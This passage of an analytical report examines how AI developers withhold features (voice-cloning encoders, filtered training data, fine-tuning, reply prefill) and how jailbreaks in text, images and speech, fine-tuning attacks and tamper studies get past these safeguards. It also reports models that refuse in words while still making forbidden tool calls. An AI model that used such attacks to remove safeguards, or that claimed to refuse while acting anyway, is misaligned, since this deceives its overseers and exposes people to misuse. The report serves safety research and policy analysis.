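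*Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes how the complete system copies a speaker's voice. The encoder takes a recording of three to 30 seconds, divides it into 12.5 frames per second, and represents each frame with 37 tokens, so three seconds of speech become roughly 1,400 tokens. The main model reads these tokens, followed by the text to be spoken, and generates new tokens for that text in the same voice. A decoder turns the new tokens into sound.

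The preset voices work without the encoder because they are already encoded as data. At the paper's rate of 2.14 kilobits per second, even a 30-second sample fits in about 8 kilobytes. But a user can't convert a new recording into the form the main model needs. Although the model can still speak in other voices, the user has no way to specify one.

Rebuilding Voxtral's encoder would be a bigger job than restoring Chameleon's ability to generate images. The encoder and decoder together have about 300 million parameters and mirror each other, so the encoder probably has around 150 million, roughly four times as many as Anole retrained. A replacement also has to produce tokens that the existing model understands. It would still be far less work than training a new speech model, because Mistral has published the main part of Voxtral, a language model with about three billion parameters.

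Mistral withheld voice copying, a feature its model was good at. In blind comparisons with ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a commercial rival, listeners preferred Voxtral 58.3% of the time when both used their standard voices and 68.4% of the time when both copied a speaker.

Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris, had made a similar choice in 2025. It published its model Kyutai TTS but withheld the voice-embedding model, which does the same job as Mistral's encoder, to prevent people from cloning voices without consent. Users chose from a library of voices that Kyutai had prepared.

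Kyutai then changed its approach with Pocket TTS, a much smaller model that runs on an ordinary laptop. Anyone can download a version that can't clone voices. To download the weights that can, users must complete a form and accept conditions on consent. Kyutai is therefore vetting access to cloning, though very lightly, instead of withholding it from everyone. OpenAI and xAI compare a consent recording with the voice sample, whereas Kyutai only collects a promise and can't see what people do after the download.

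The form does help people who have already lost their speech, because it lets them use an old recording, while the stricter checks exclude them. It also gives Kyutai a record of who accepted the terms, which might matter if someone discovered abuse.

Neither arrangement fully prevents voice cloning. People have reported approximate cloning without the missing part, and copies of the cloning weights that are available without filling in the form. An approximate copy of a voice may be useless for dubbing a film but good enough to deceive someone over a poor phone line, so lower quality doesn't reduce every risk equally.

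### The *Deep Ignorance* experiments

Filtering the training data goes further than either of these methods because it aims to stop the model from learning the dangerous material at all. To test how well filtering works, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all of the text and others on a filtered version. The filter targeted fairly harmless biology that could stand in for knowledge about biological weapons.

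The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. Software then searched the training data for the terms, and more than nine in ten documents passed without further checks. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier checked the rest and removed only those it classified as being about the target subjects. This filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

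A stronger version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. When the researchers used the classifier in the final stage, only 4.96% were removed, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

The standard test, WMDP-Bio, can overstate what a model knows. Each question has four answers, so a model that knows nothing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder test in which the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

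The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, but the models still showed substantial resistance. According to the paper, this was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models. Many businesses fine-tune open models for harmless reasons and could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

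Filtering leaves a large gap because a model can still use dangerous facts it never learned if they appear in its prompt. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it did well on their biology questions. An agent with web search could therefore recover much of what filtering removed, although the extra harm is limited because a person who can find the right page can also read it without the model. Circuit breaking helped to close this gap, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

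Filtering training data also appears to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviors. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can find, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or try to help with a crime.

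### A challenge to the resistance results

In October 2026 a second group, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, tested the same published models and reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They made a change to the filtered model that needed no extra data or training and did not alter its answers. They then trained it on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates and compared it with the other models.

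| Model | Accuracy on questions used in training | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The change eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage on the questions it trained on and about 60% of its disadvantage on unseen ones. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the published filtered one without removing any knowledge from it. At least part of the resistance in the *Deep Ignorance* results therefore seems to come from how the weights happened to be arranged rather than from missing knowledge.

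Rosati and colleagues also show mathematically that a model's lack of information about the forbidden material doesn't guarantee that the ability is hard to restore. Let *I* be the amount of that information in the model's weights or outputs, and let *τ* be the number of training updates an attacker needs to restore the ability. A guarantee based on information alone would be a lower bound *B*(*I*) on *τ* that holds for every model with that *I*. Rosati and colleagues construct a model with *I* = 0 that recovers the ability in one update, so *B*(0) can be at most 1, which is a negligible delay.

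That proof rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that every filtered model recovers quickly, since the construction is deliberately simple. The experiment is more relevant to real models, but it had three runs per model, with results that varied by several percentage points, and the filtered model still did somewhat worse on unseen questions. It also used 293 updates on test questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 10,000 steps on scientific text. Rosati and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they suggest that filtering may provide "little to no" resistance.

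Still, an attacker can choose the fastest method available, so a developer should plan for the weakest result. O'Brien and colleagues had acknowledged that other attacks might work better than theirs. Their figure of 10,000 steps is best understood as the result of one kind of attack, not a measure of how long the protection lasts.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied data removal to a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the model's weights in November 2026. NIST, the American standards agency, had reported that the safeguards on Moonshot's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks in tests by the US and British governments.

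Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the ability to security-related text in the general data for the middle stage of training and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

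Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so it could measure their effect. Its internal test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for K3 and a rival open model as well:

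| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed 9.5 percentage points of a 57-point improvement over K3, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the gain. Even that small effect is uncertain. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test had only 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If it had 21, the released model solved 17 and the uncut model solved 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

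Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, and it did not claim to have made the model harmless. By its own figures it succeeded, since the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one did not. A developer can meet this modest standard and still publish a very capable hacking tool. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations in June, and five months later anyone could download a comparable model.

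Data removal may have achieved so little here because Moonshot applied it late in training. According to the launch post on Moonshot's Kimi site, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so removing material from the later stages could not remove what K3 had already learned. Removing material from those stages may still be sensible, because Rosati and colleagues found in a test on a very small model that material used late in training tended to come back faster than material used early.

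Hacking is also much harder to filter out of training data than the biology in *Deep Ignorance*. A filter can remove articles about particular viruses, but much of what a model needs to know to break a program is how the program works. Moonshot couldn't filter out that general programming skill because programming is the model's main selling point.

### Cost, quality and lost uses

| Model | What the developer withheld | Cost of restoring it | Quality recovered | What legitimate users lost |
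|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Image output | 5,859 pictures and four processor-hours | High, judged only from examples | All image output, for a few weeks |
| Voxtral TTS and Kyutai TTS | The part that encodes a new voice | No reliable figure, but a replacement needs its own training | Approximate, according to reports | Use of their own or another consenting person's voice |
| The *Deep Ignorance* models | Text about certain areas of biology | More than 305 million tokens in one test, far less in another | 54% on unseen questions, against 60% for an unfiltered model | Specialist biology, with no measured loss elsewhere |
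| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking material from later training | No published figure | Most of the ability was never removed | Some help with security work |

Computing time is a poor guide to how hard these restorations are. The training that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood took 17 hours on two processors, or about $100 at the same assumed price as before. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run several thousand more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. Their attacks used an existing dataset that, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble because few people have the expertise. Anyone can find a few thousand pictures, however.

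Leaving out a component disables a whole function. Filtering can be narrower, but only if the developer pays for a good classifier, and keyword filtering alone would discard much harmless science. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much its cuts weakened K3.1 Pro. The model scored 65.7% on a programming test, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, but Moonshot gave no programming score for the version without the cuts.

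Filtered models can still use documents they are given, which also reduces the loss for researchers. A virologist can supply papers that were left out of the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could connect it to a database of sensitive research only for users it trusts. The company could then offer vetted access without training a second model, and anyone who stole the weights would not get the database with them. A developer that publishes the weights can't control access this way, because anyone who has the model can connect it to any documents they can find.

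## How gates on hosted models hold against jailbreaks and fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it or delete its filters. Someone attacking a hosted model can only send requests to the developer's servers or, with some models, pay the developer to fine-tune a private copy. An attacker's chance of success depends mainly on how many separate gates a request has to get past.

### What an attacker has to defeat

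If a trained refusal is the only gate, the attacker has to find wording that makes one model comply. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, tried 30 known jailbreaks on 100 harmful text requests. GPT-5.2 did best of the five models, yet at least one jailbreak worked on it for 94 of the requests, and the three most effective jailbreaks together worked for 63. Fixed scripts mostly failed, and the most reliable attacks adapted to the model's answers over several turns, which takes more computation.

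Counting refusals would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than checking whether its answers were safe. Qwen3Guard, a classifier that Ma and colleagues used as a second judge, labelled 81% of the model's answers as refusals but only 54% as safe. It therefore labelled more than a quarter of the answers as both refusals and unsafe, which can happen when a model declines at first and then helps anyway.

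If there is also a classifier, the attacker needs a request that gets the main model to comply and that the classifier classes as harmless. If the system checks answers too, the answer also has to pass. OpenAI's checks on ChatGPT Images 2.0, for example, caught most of the forbidden images that the model itself would make.

No prompt can run a function that the server doesn't offer. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested how much this matters for agents. They gave six models simulated tools for handling records in fields such as medicine, finance and law, then tried to get the models to fetch data they should not access. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs and cost about $120 in API fees.

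The models often refused in words while still making the forbidden request to the tool. When the developer's instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text in 266 of the attacks, but in 211 of those (79%) it also attempted a forbidden tool call. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%, largely because it used tools less often.

Cartagena and Teixeira then added software that blocked forbidden requests before they reached the tools. The models attempted these requests about as often as before, but the rate at which they revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. GLM-4.7 improved the most, yet the published averages imply that it still revealed personal data in roughly a third of attacks with blocking on. The software was designed to stop every request on the forbidden list, so the data was probably reaching the model through allowed requests.

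Removing a function is the strongest gate only if users can't get the same result another way. For example, xAI's block on image edits that put people in revealing clothing covered Grok's account on X but not its app or website. A good classifier on all three would have protected people better than a complete block on one.

### Jailbreaks in pictures

A filter that checks only typed text misses words inside a picture. OpenAI prepared for this in 2023, before it let the public send images to GPT-4. It tested the model with screenshots of a large set of known text jailbreaks, and in other safety tests it replaced up to two words of a request with pictures that meant the same thing. It also trained the model on similar mixtures of words and pictures, and added software that reads the text in an image and passes it to the existing filters.

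After the training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. The training and the outside safeguards together reached OpenAI's target of 100% on screenshots of its text refusal tests. OpenAI didn't publish the number of attempts, and it tested attacks it already knew about.

The later test results below are all from January 2026. "Judge" refers to the AI model that classified each result as harmful or not.

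| Modality | Model and release year | Attempts | Judge | Harmful results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | GPT-5.2 (2025) | 8,138 | Qwen3Guard | 2.8% |
| Image input | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 8,138 | Qwen3Guard | 24.6% |
| Image input | Grok 4.1 Fast (2025) | 8,138 | Qwen3Guard | 31.7% |
| Image input | Doubao 1.8 (2025) | 8,138 | Qwen3Guard | 41.3% |
| Speech input | GPT-4o Realtime (2024) | 520 requests in each of five speaking styles | GPT-4o | 57.9% in the most effective style |
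| Speech input | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 520 requests in each of five speaking styles | GPT-4o | 88.7% in the most effective style |
| Image output | Nano Banana Pro (2025) | 300 | Grok 4 Fast | 27.7% |
| Image output | Seedream 4.5 (2025) | 300 | Grok 4 Fast | 38.3% |

The image input and image output results are from Ma and colleagues. Each image input figure is an average over three published sets of attacks.

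GPT-5.2 did far better against jailbreaks with images than against text jailbreaks, but this doesn't show that image inputs are safer. The text attacks could adapt to the model's answers, while the image attacks were fixed in advance because making new adversarial images is slow and unreliable. The image results are best read as evidence of resistance to attacks that developers could already have studied.

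GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to 92.1% of 4,852 harmful requests that combined pictures and text without any jailbreak, compared with 97.2% for the jailbreaks. Its worst result was 88.7%, on memes, where the harm often depends on what the picture implies.

### Jailbreaks in speech

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same jailbreaks as text and as synthetic speech. On GPT-4o Realtime, OpenAI's model for spoken conversation, the success rate rose from 44.4% in text to 57.9% in speech. The comparison favours speech somewhat, because the researchers tried five speaking styles and reported the most successful one. Speech made little difference on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where text jailbreaks already worked 86.2% of the time. On the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Omni, speech reduced the success rate from 98.9% to 84.6%.

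An attack that could revise its request over 30 rounds succeeded against GPT-4o Realtime 89% of the time in an ordinary voice and 95% of the time with the more effective speaking styles. Being able to revise the request therefore seems to matter more than the speaking style.

The way a request is spoken can affect whether a model gives a harmful answer. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, a 2026 study, compared recordings of the same words spoken in different ways. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful answers to 21.2% of the emotionally spoken requests and to only about 2% to 3% of the control recordings. The effect was smaller on GPT-4o.

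*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) reports that attacks mixing speech with other audio succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4% of the time, compared with 13.4% and 23.0% for two older kinds of audio attack. A separate guard model cut the older attacks' success rates to 0% and 3%, although it had not been trained on them. A filter that reads only a transcript would miss any part of an attack that the transcript leaves out.

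The time these attacks take is harder to estimate. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have done little systematic study of the trade-off between an attack's success rate and how long it takes.

### Jailbreaks that produce pictures

For image output, Ma and colleagues tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 with 100 prompts each on nudity, violence and hate, trying each prompt once. The table shows rates for the stronger of two attacks. An older attack produced harmful images 3% of the time on Nano Banana Pro and 14% on Seedream.

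Seedream's average doesn't show how widely its results varied by subject. Under the stronger attack, it refused more than half of the requests for nudity or violence, and produced a harmful image for 12% of the nudity requests and 19% of the violence requests. It refused only 11% of the requests for hateful images and produced a harmful image for 84% of them. A filter that works well on one subject may block very little on another, so a single success rate is a poor guide to how well a particular feature is withheld.

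### When a refusal learned in text carries over

Developers do most refusal training with text, partly because harmful examples with pictures, sound or video are much harder to collect (*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, 2026). They rely on the model to apply this training to other kinds of input.

Refusals learned from text carry over well to speech when a spoken request means the same as a written one. The model turns both into internal numbers, and if those numbers are similar enough, both requests trigger the same refusal. Refusals carry over less well when a sentence and a picture are harmful only in combination, because neither resembles the text that the model learned to refuse. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that openly harmful text reliably triggered refusals, but risky pairs of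 images and text often did not.

OpenAI found very good transfer from text to speech in GPT-4o. In 2024 it converted its text safety tests into synthetic speech and checked transcripts of the spoken answers:

| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were not unsafe | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests not wrongly refused | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These tests used clean synthetic voices. OpenAI also reported anecdotal evidence that safeguards weakened with background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions.

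*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) largely confirmed OpenAI's result for plain harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of them in English text and 92.1% in clean speech. The later jailbreak studies test something harder, so they don't really contradict OpenAI. A model can detect a dangerous request in either form and still comply when a skilled attacker makes it.

Wang and colleagues found one safeguard that did not carry over from text to speech. They asked models to repeat, format or save secrets such as account numbers and passwords for software, and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the answers. Gemini 3 Pro revealed the secret in 23.9% of cases in text, 77.7% in clean speech and 81.2% in speech with varied voices and background noise. The test is strict, since someone who dictates their own account number may well want to hear it back. But the requests were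 the same in text and speech, so the strictness does not explain the difference.

The model can also fail to act on something that only the sound reveals. In another test, a child's voice asked for help with tasks suited to adults, such as using a power drill. GPT-4o's audio model answered every request as if an adult had asked. Gemini 3 Pro took the child's age into account 39.5% of the time. When the researchers wrote "The speaker is a child" next to the request, the best text model responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. The leading speech models could usually tell that the speaker was a child if asked, so the main problem was using that information.

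Making text and speech more alike inside the model should improve the transfer of refusals, but it has a drawback. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) argues that jailbreaks will then transfer better too. Suppose the model's internal states for written and spoken versions of the same requests follow the distributions *P*(text) and *P*(audio). Their Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different they are. If it is below *δ*, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in the chance of an unsafe answer:

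|Pr(unsafe, audio) − Pr(unsafe, text)| ≤ √(*δ*/2)

If *δ* is 0.02, a jailbreak's chances of working in text and in speech can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If *δ* is 2, the limit is 100 points, which any two probabilities satisfy. As the two modalities become more similar, a jailbreak that works in text becomes almost as likely to work in speech. The developer then has one set of weaknesses to fix instead of two, but attackers also have only one set to find.

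Developers can strengthen a weak refusal without collecting new examples. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions* identified the internal pattern that accompanies refusals of harmful text and amplified it when the model received other kinds of input. On Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, refusals of video jailbreaks rose by 59.4%. But harmless pictures and video can also push a model towards this pattern, so a crude version of the fix would block legitimate requests.

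Separate classifiers can also work on types of input they were not trained on. *OmniGuard* (2025) trained a classifier on three of four modalities (text, images, video and audio) and tested it on the one left out. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79.4 on the missing modality and 81.8 on those it had trained on. On audio it scored only about 65 whether or not the training data included audio, so it transferred well to audio but did not protect well there.

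When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0, an expert on biological weapons judged that a few of the model's images, such as infographics, were accurate enough that they might help a novice make something dangerous. OpenAI therefore wrote a version of its biology policy for images and applied it to everything going into and out of the generator. On a test set of 772 images, the monitor performed about as well as OpenAI's similar safeguards for text.

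### Paid fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy on its own servers, and the customer uses the copy through the API. The customer never receives the weights, but the training changes them, and the model's refusals depend on them.

A customer's fine-tuning doesn't change the weights of a separate classifier, so the classifier can still check requests and answers, provided the company applies it to fine-tuned models. But if fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, more harmful requests will succeed. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful answers that remain, so that 0.5% of the requests succeed. Without the refusals, 10% succeed, or 20 times as many, even if the classifier works as well as before.

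*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could remove a model's refusals almost entirely. The most severe attacks produced models that gave specific, high-quality answers to nearly any harmful request. The attacks worked on the strongest models that major companies offered for fine-tuning, despite those services' moderation systems.

By late 2025, OpenAI rejected a customer's whole fine-tuning job if its filters flagged a single example, and it ran another safety check after training, according to *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025). The filters blocked that paper's early jailbreak attempts. They would also stop an honest customer's entire job if they wrongly flagged one example in a large medical or legal dataset.

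OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, it stopped organisations that had never used the service from starting. Existing active customers can train new models until 6 January 2027, according to an email from OpenAI quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the versions they are based on, so any with weakened refusals could stay in use for some time.

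Ending new training protects refusals better than any screening could. But the quoted parts of the email don't mention safety, and the developer who posted them guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Some customers will probably move to open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without anyone checking their training examples.

### API options that developers have withdrawn

Anthropic used to let customers write the beginning of Claude's reply, which the model would then continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this for skipping introductions, getting answers in a fixed data format and keeping Claude in character during role-play. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models, the API returns an error if a customer tries it. Anthropic tells customers to use other formatting options or put instructions in the system prompt instead.

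The change has a safety benefit. Models usually refuse at the start of a reply, so a customer who controls the start has some influence over whether the model refuses. The server now rejects every request that sets the start of the reply, however the customer words it. But safety may not have been the reason for the change, because Anthropic's advice to developers is about formatting.

Anthropic also limits the reuse of a model's reasoning. Developers can send Claude's earlier reasoning back with a later request so that it doesn't have to start again. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, for recent models including Fable and Mythos, the API can leave out reasoning that came from a different account if that account is no longer in good standing. Claude then answers the request without it. This probably makes it harder for someone whose account Anthropic has suspended to continue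 the same work from another one, though they could still ask the model to redo the reasoning.

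## Whether withholding features reduces harm

A jailbreak test measures how often a restriction on a feature fails under attack. It can't measure how many people would otherwise have misused the feature or what they do once blocked, and the harm prevented depends on both.

### Refusals, misuse and harm

Developers usually publish the share of bad requests that a system refuses in a test. This doesn't show how often people misuse the real product, because real users make different requests and can try again after a refusal. Nor does the amount of misuse show how much harm results, since users who are blocked may succeed elsewhere, and those who aren't may still fail to do harm.

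According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI searched for the results and found YouTube videos with fewer than ten views and a meme with 108.

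A refusal test would count this as a success, and the refusal did keep ChatGPT out of the planning. But it didn't stop the campaign, which seems to have flopped for other reasons. (By the user's own account, social media platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days.)

In biology, people have obtained dual-use information from models despite safeguards, but they may not be able to do much with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to several leading models of mid-2025 for tasks done on a computer. These novices were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a large randomised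 trial in a physical laboratory, where access to models did not help novices complete the main sequence of tasks. However, so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and models have improved a great deal since.

### A formula for prevented misuse

The number of misuses that a gate prevents is roughly

*P* = *A* × *s* × (1 − *r*)

where *A* is the number of attempts, *s* is the share that the gate stops, and *r* is the share of stopped users who succeed elsewhere. The numbers in this example are invented:

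| | Gate with fewer substitutes | Gate with many substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share stopped | 80% | 30% |
| Stopped users who succeed elsewhere | 60% | 90% |
| Attempts stopped | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Misuse prevented | 3,200 | 300 |

The first gate stops fewer than three times as many attempts as the second but prevents more than ten times as much misuse. Even if the second gate stopped everyone, it would prevent only 1,000 misuses, fewer than the first gate does, because nine in ten users would succeed elsewhere.

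An "attempt" in the formula must mean one person's whole effort, not a single request, because a persistent user may eventually get past a filter that blocks most requests. Using a test's refusal rate directly can therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit.

A substitute may also do less damage than the withheld feature, because it is worse or harder to use. If it does a fraction *q* of the feature's harm, the formula becomes *A* × *s* × (1 − *r* × *q*). With *q* at 75%, the first gate prevents the equivalent of 4,400 full misuses and the second 975. A poor substitute matters most where substitution is common, and it more than triples the harm that the second gate prevents.

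The value of delay is harder to include because it depends on what happens in the meantime. Keeping a hacking tool from someone for three months can prevent an attack if the target installs a fix in that time. Keeping someone from making a fake nude of a classmate for three months mostly postpones the harm, although some people will lose interest.

Any estimate of a gate's benefit should also subtract the harm to legitimate users. Suppose each product receives a million acceptable requests and wrongly blocks 1% of them. The first gate then blocks about three acceptable requests for every misuse it prevents, and the second about 33. Blocking three hairstyle pictures to prevent one fake nude is a fair trade. The trade is worse when the lost feature matters as much as face descriptions did to blind users.

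For catastrophic risks, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, replace the share stopped with the time it takes to get past the safeguards. They write the risk as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. Testers measure how many hours it takes to get each harmful request answered, and the developer adds those hours to the time an attacker would need. Suppose a novice needs 10 days of help from an unprotected model and the safeguards add 20 days. The novice now has to work until day 30 to have the chance of success they would have had on day 10, and anyone unwilling to spend 30 days gives up first.

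On this view, safeguards that a tester can beat may still prevent harm if beating them takes longer than most attackers will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The hours measured in testing also matter much less if attackers can get help from a rival model without evading any safeguards.

### Where blocked users can go

OpenAI held back Voice Engine because it feared impersonation, but people could still clone voices with other companies' products. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports reviewed voice-cloning products from six companies and concluded that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users only to tick a box confirming that they had the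 right to clone the voice, or to make a similar statement (IT Brew, 2025). The testers could "easily create" a clone from publicly available audio on four of the products (Axios, *AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025).

The other two products, from Descript and Resemble AI, did somewhat better. Descript required a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports found this easy to bypass too. That is probably why Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* counts five products with weak safeguards instead of four.

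The review measured how easy it was to find a substitute, not how many people used one. Still, a fraudster can easily tick a box, so most fraudsters OpenAI turned away in 2025 could probably have cloned a voice elsewhere. How much harm this caused is unknown. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) cites the nearly $3 billion Americans lost to imposter scams in 2023, but that total isn't limited to scams that used AI voices.

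*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence of which tools people use to make sexualised images. The researchers collected posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask for fake sexual images of real people. The posts covered 41 days from 27 January 2026, less than two weeks after xAI restricted edits of real people on X. The researchers identified 24,105 images and videos. Detection software attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to the Wan model. Users can download these models and run them without a filter. The researchers saw few cases of jailbroken mainstream products.

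Better gates on hosted products could therefore have prevented little of what appeared on that board. But the board attracts people who have already decided to look for a substitute. Its data would leave out the people a gate is most likely to stop, such as someone who asked ChatGPT for such an image, got a refusal and gave up.

Most people who requested images on the board lacked the skill to make them. They posted a photograph and waited for one of a small group of active producers, the busiest of whom made 780 items. Commercial undressing sites are easier to use, and Cui and colleagues cite earlier research that found prices as low as $0.06 an image. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that search engines link directly to such tools, which also advertise on large social networks.

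Deleting a tool after release seems to achieve little. Nearly all the sexual models people shared on the board came through one archive, and 63% of those had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites reports that about 5,000 deepfake models moved to Hugging Face after Civitai, another site for sharing models, banned them.

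Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied the closure of a whole website, a blunter restriction than a feature gate. MrDeepfakes, a major site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against publishing such images. The researchers used activity in sections for other kinds of pornography to estimate how much deepfake activity three other sites would have had without the closure and the new law. Actual activity was higher on all three, by about 3,294 posts a week on 4chan's request board, 737 on an unnamed forum, and 103 in the AI section of an unnamed image site.

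These increases can't be used to calculate a substitution rate, because nobody knows how many MrDeepfakes users stopped instead of moving elsewhere. Displacement alone could hardly explain thousands of extra posts unless MrDeepfakes had been far busier towards the end, since it had 48,734 posts in about seven years, an average of roughly 130 a week. Better AI tools may explain some of the growth, and the rise on the forum began in March, before either event. The study is good evidence that the closure and the law did not reduce activity on these sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase.

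A user who is blocked from using a closed model for hacking can get similar help from a downloadable model some months later. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the leading downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The downloadable models were also cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

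In June, the security writer Tom Uren prematurely concluded that open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). In July, a joint British and American assessment still placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest models on hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). But by November Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5, so the restriction delayed access to comparable capabilities by months, not years.

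### Who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines whether months of delay help defenders at all. It models the release of a whole model's weights, but much of its reasoning also applies to gates on single features. It considers well-resourced attackers, who can steal a model, copy it or buy access through someone else; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders spread across many organisations.

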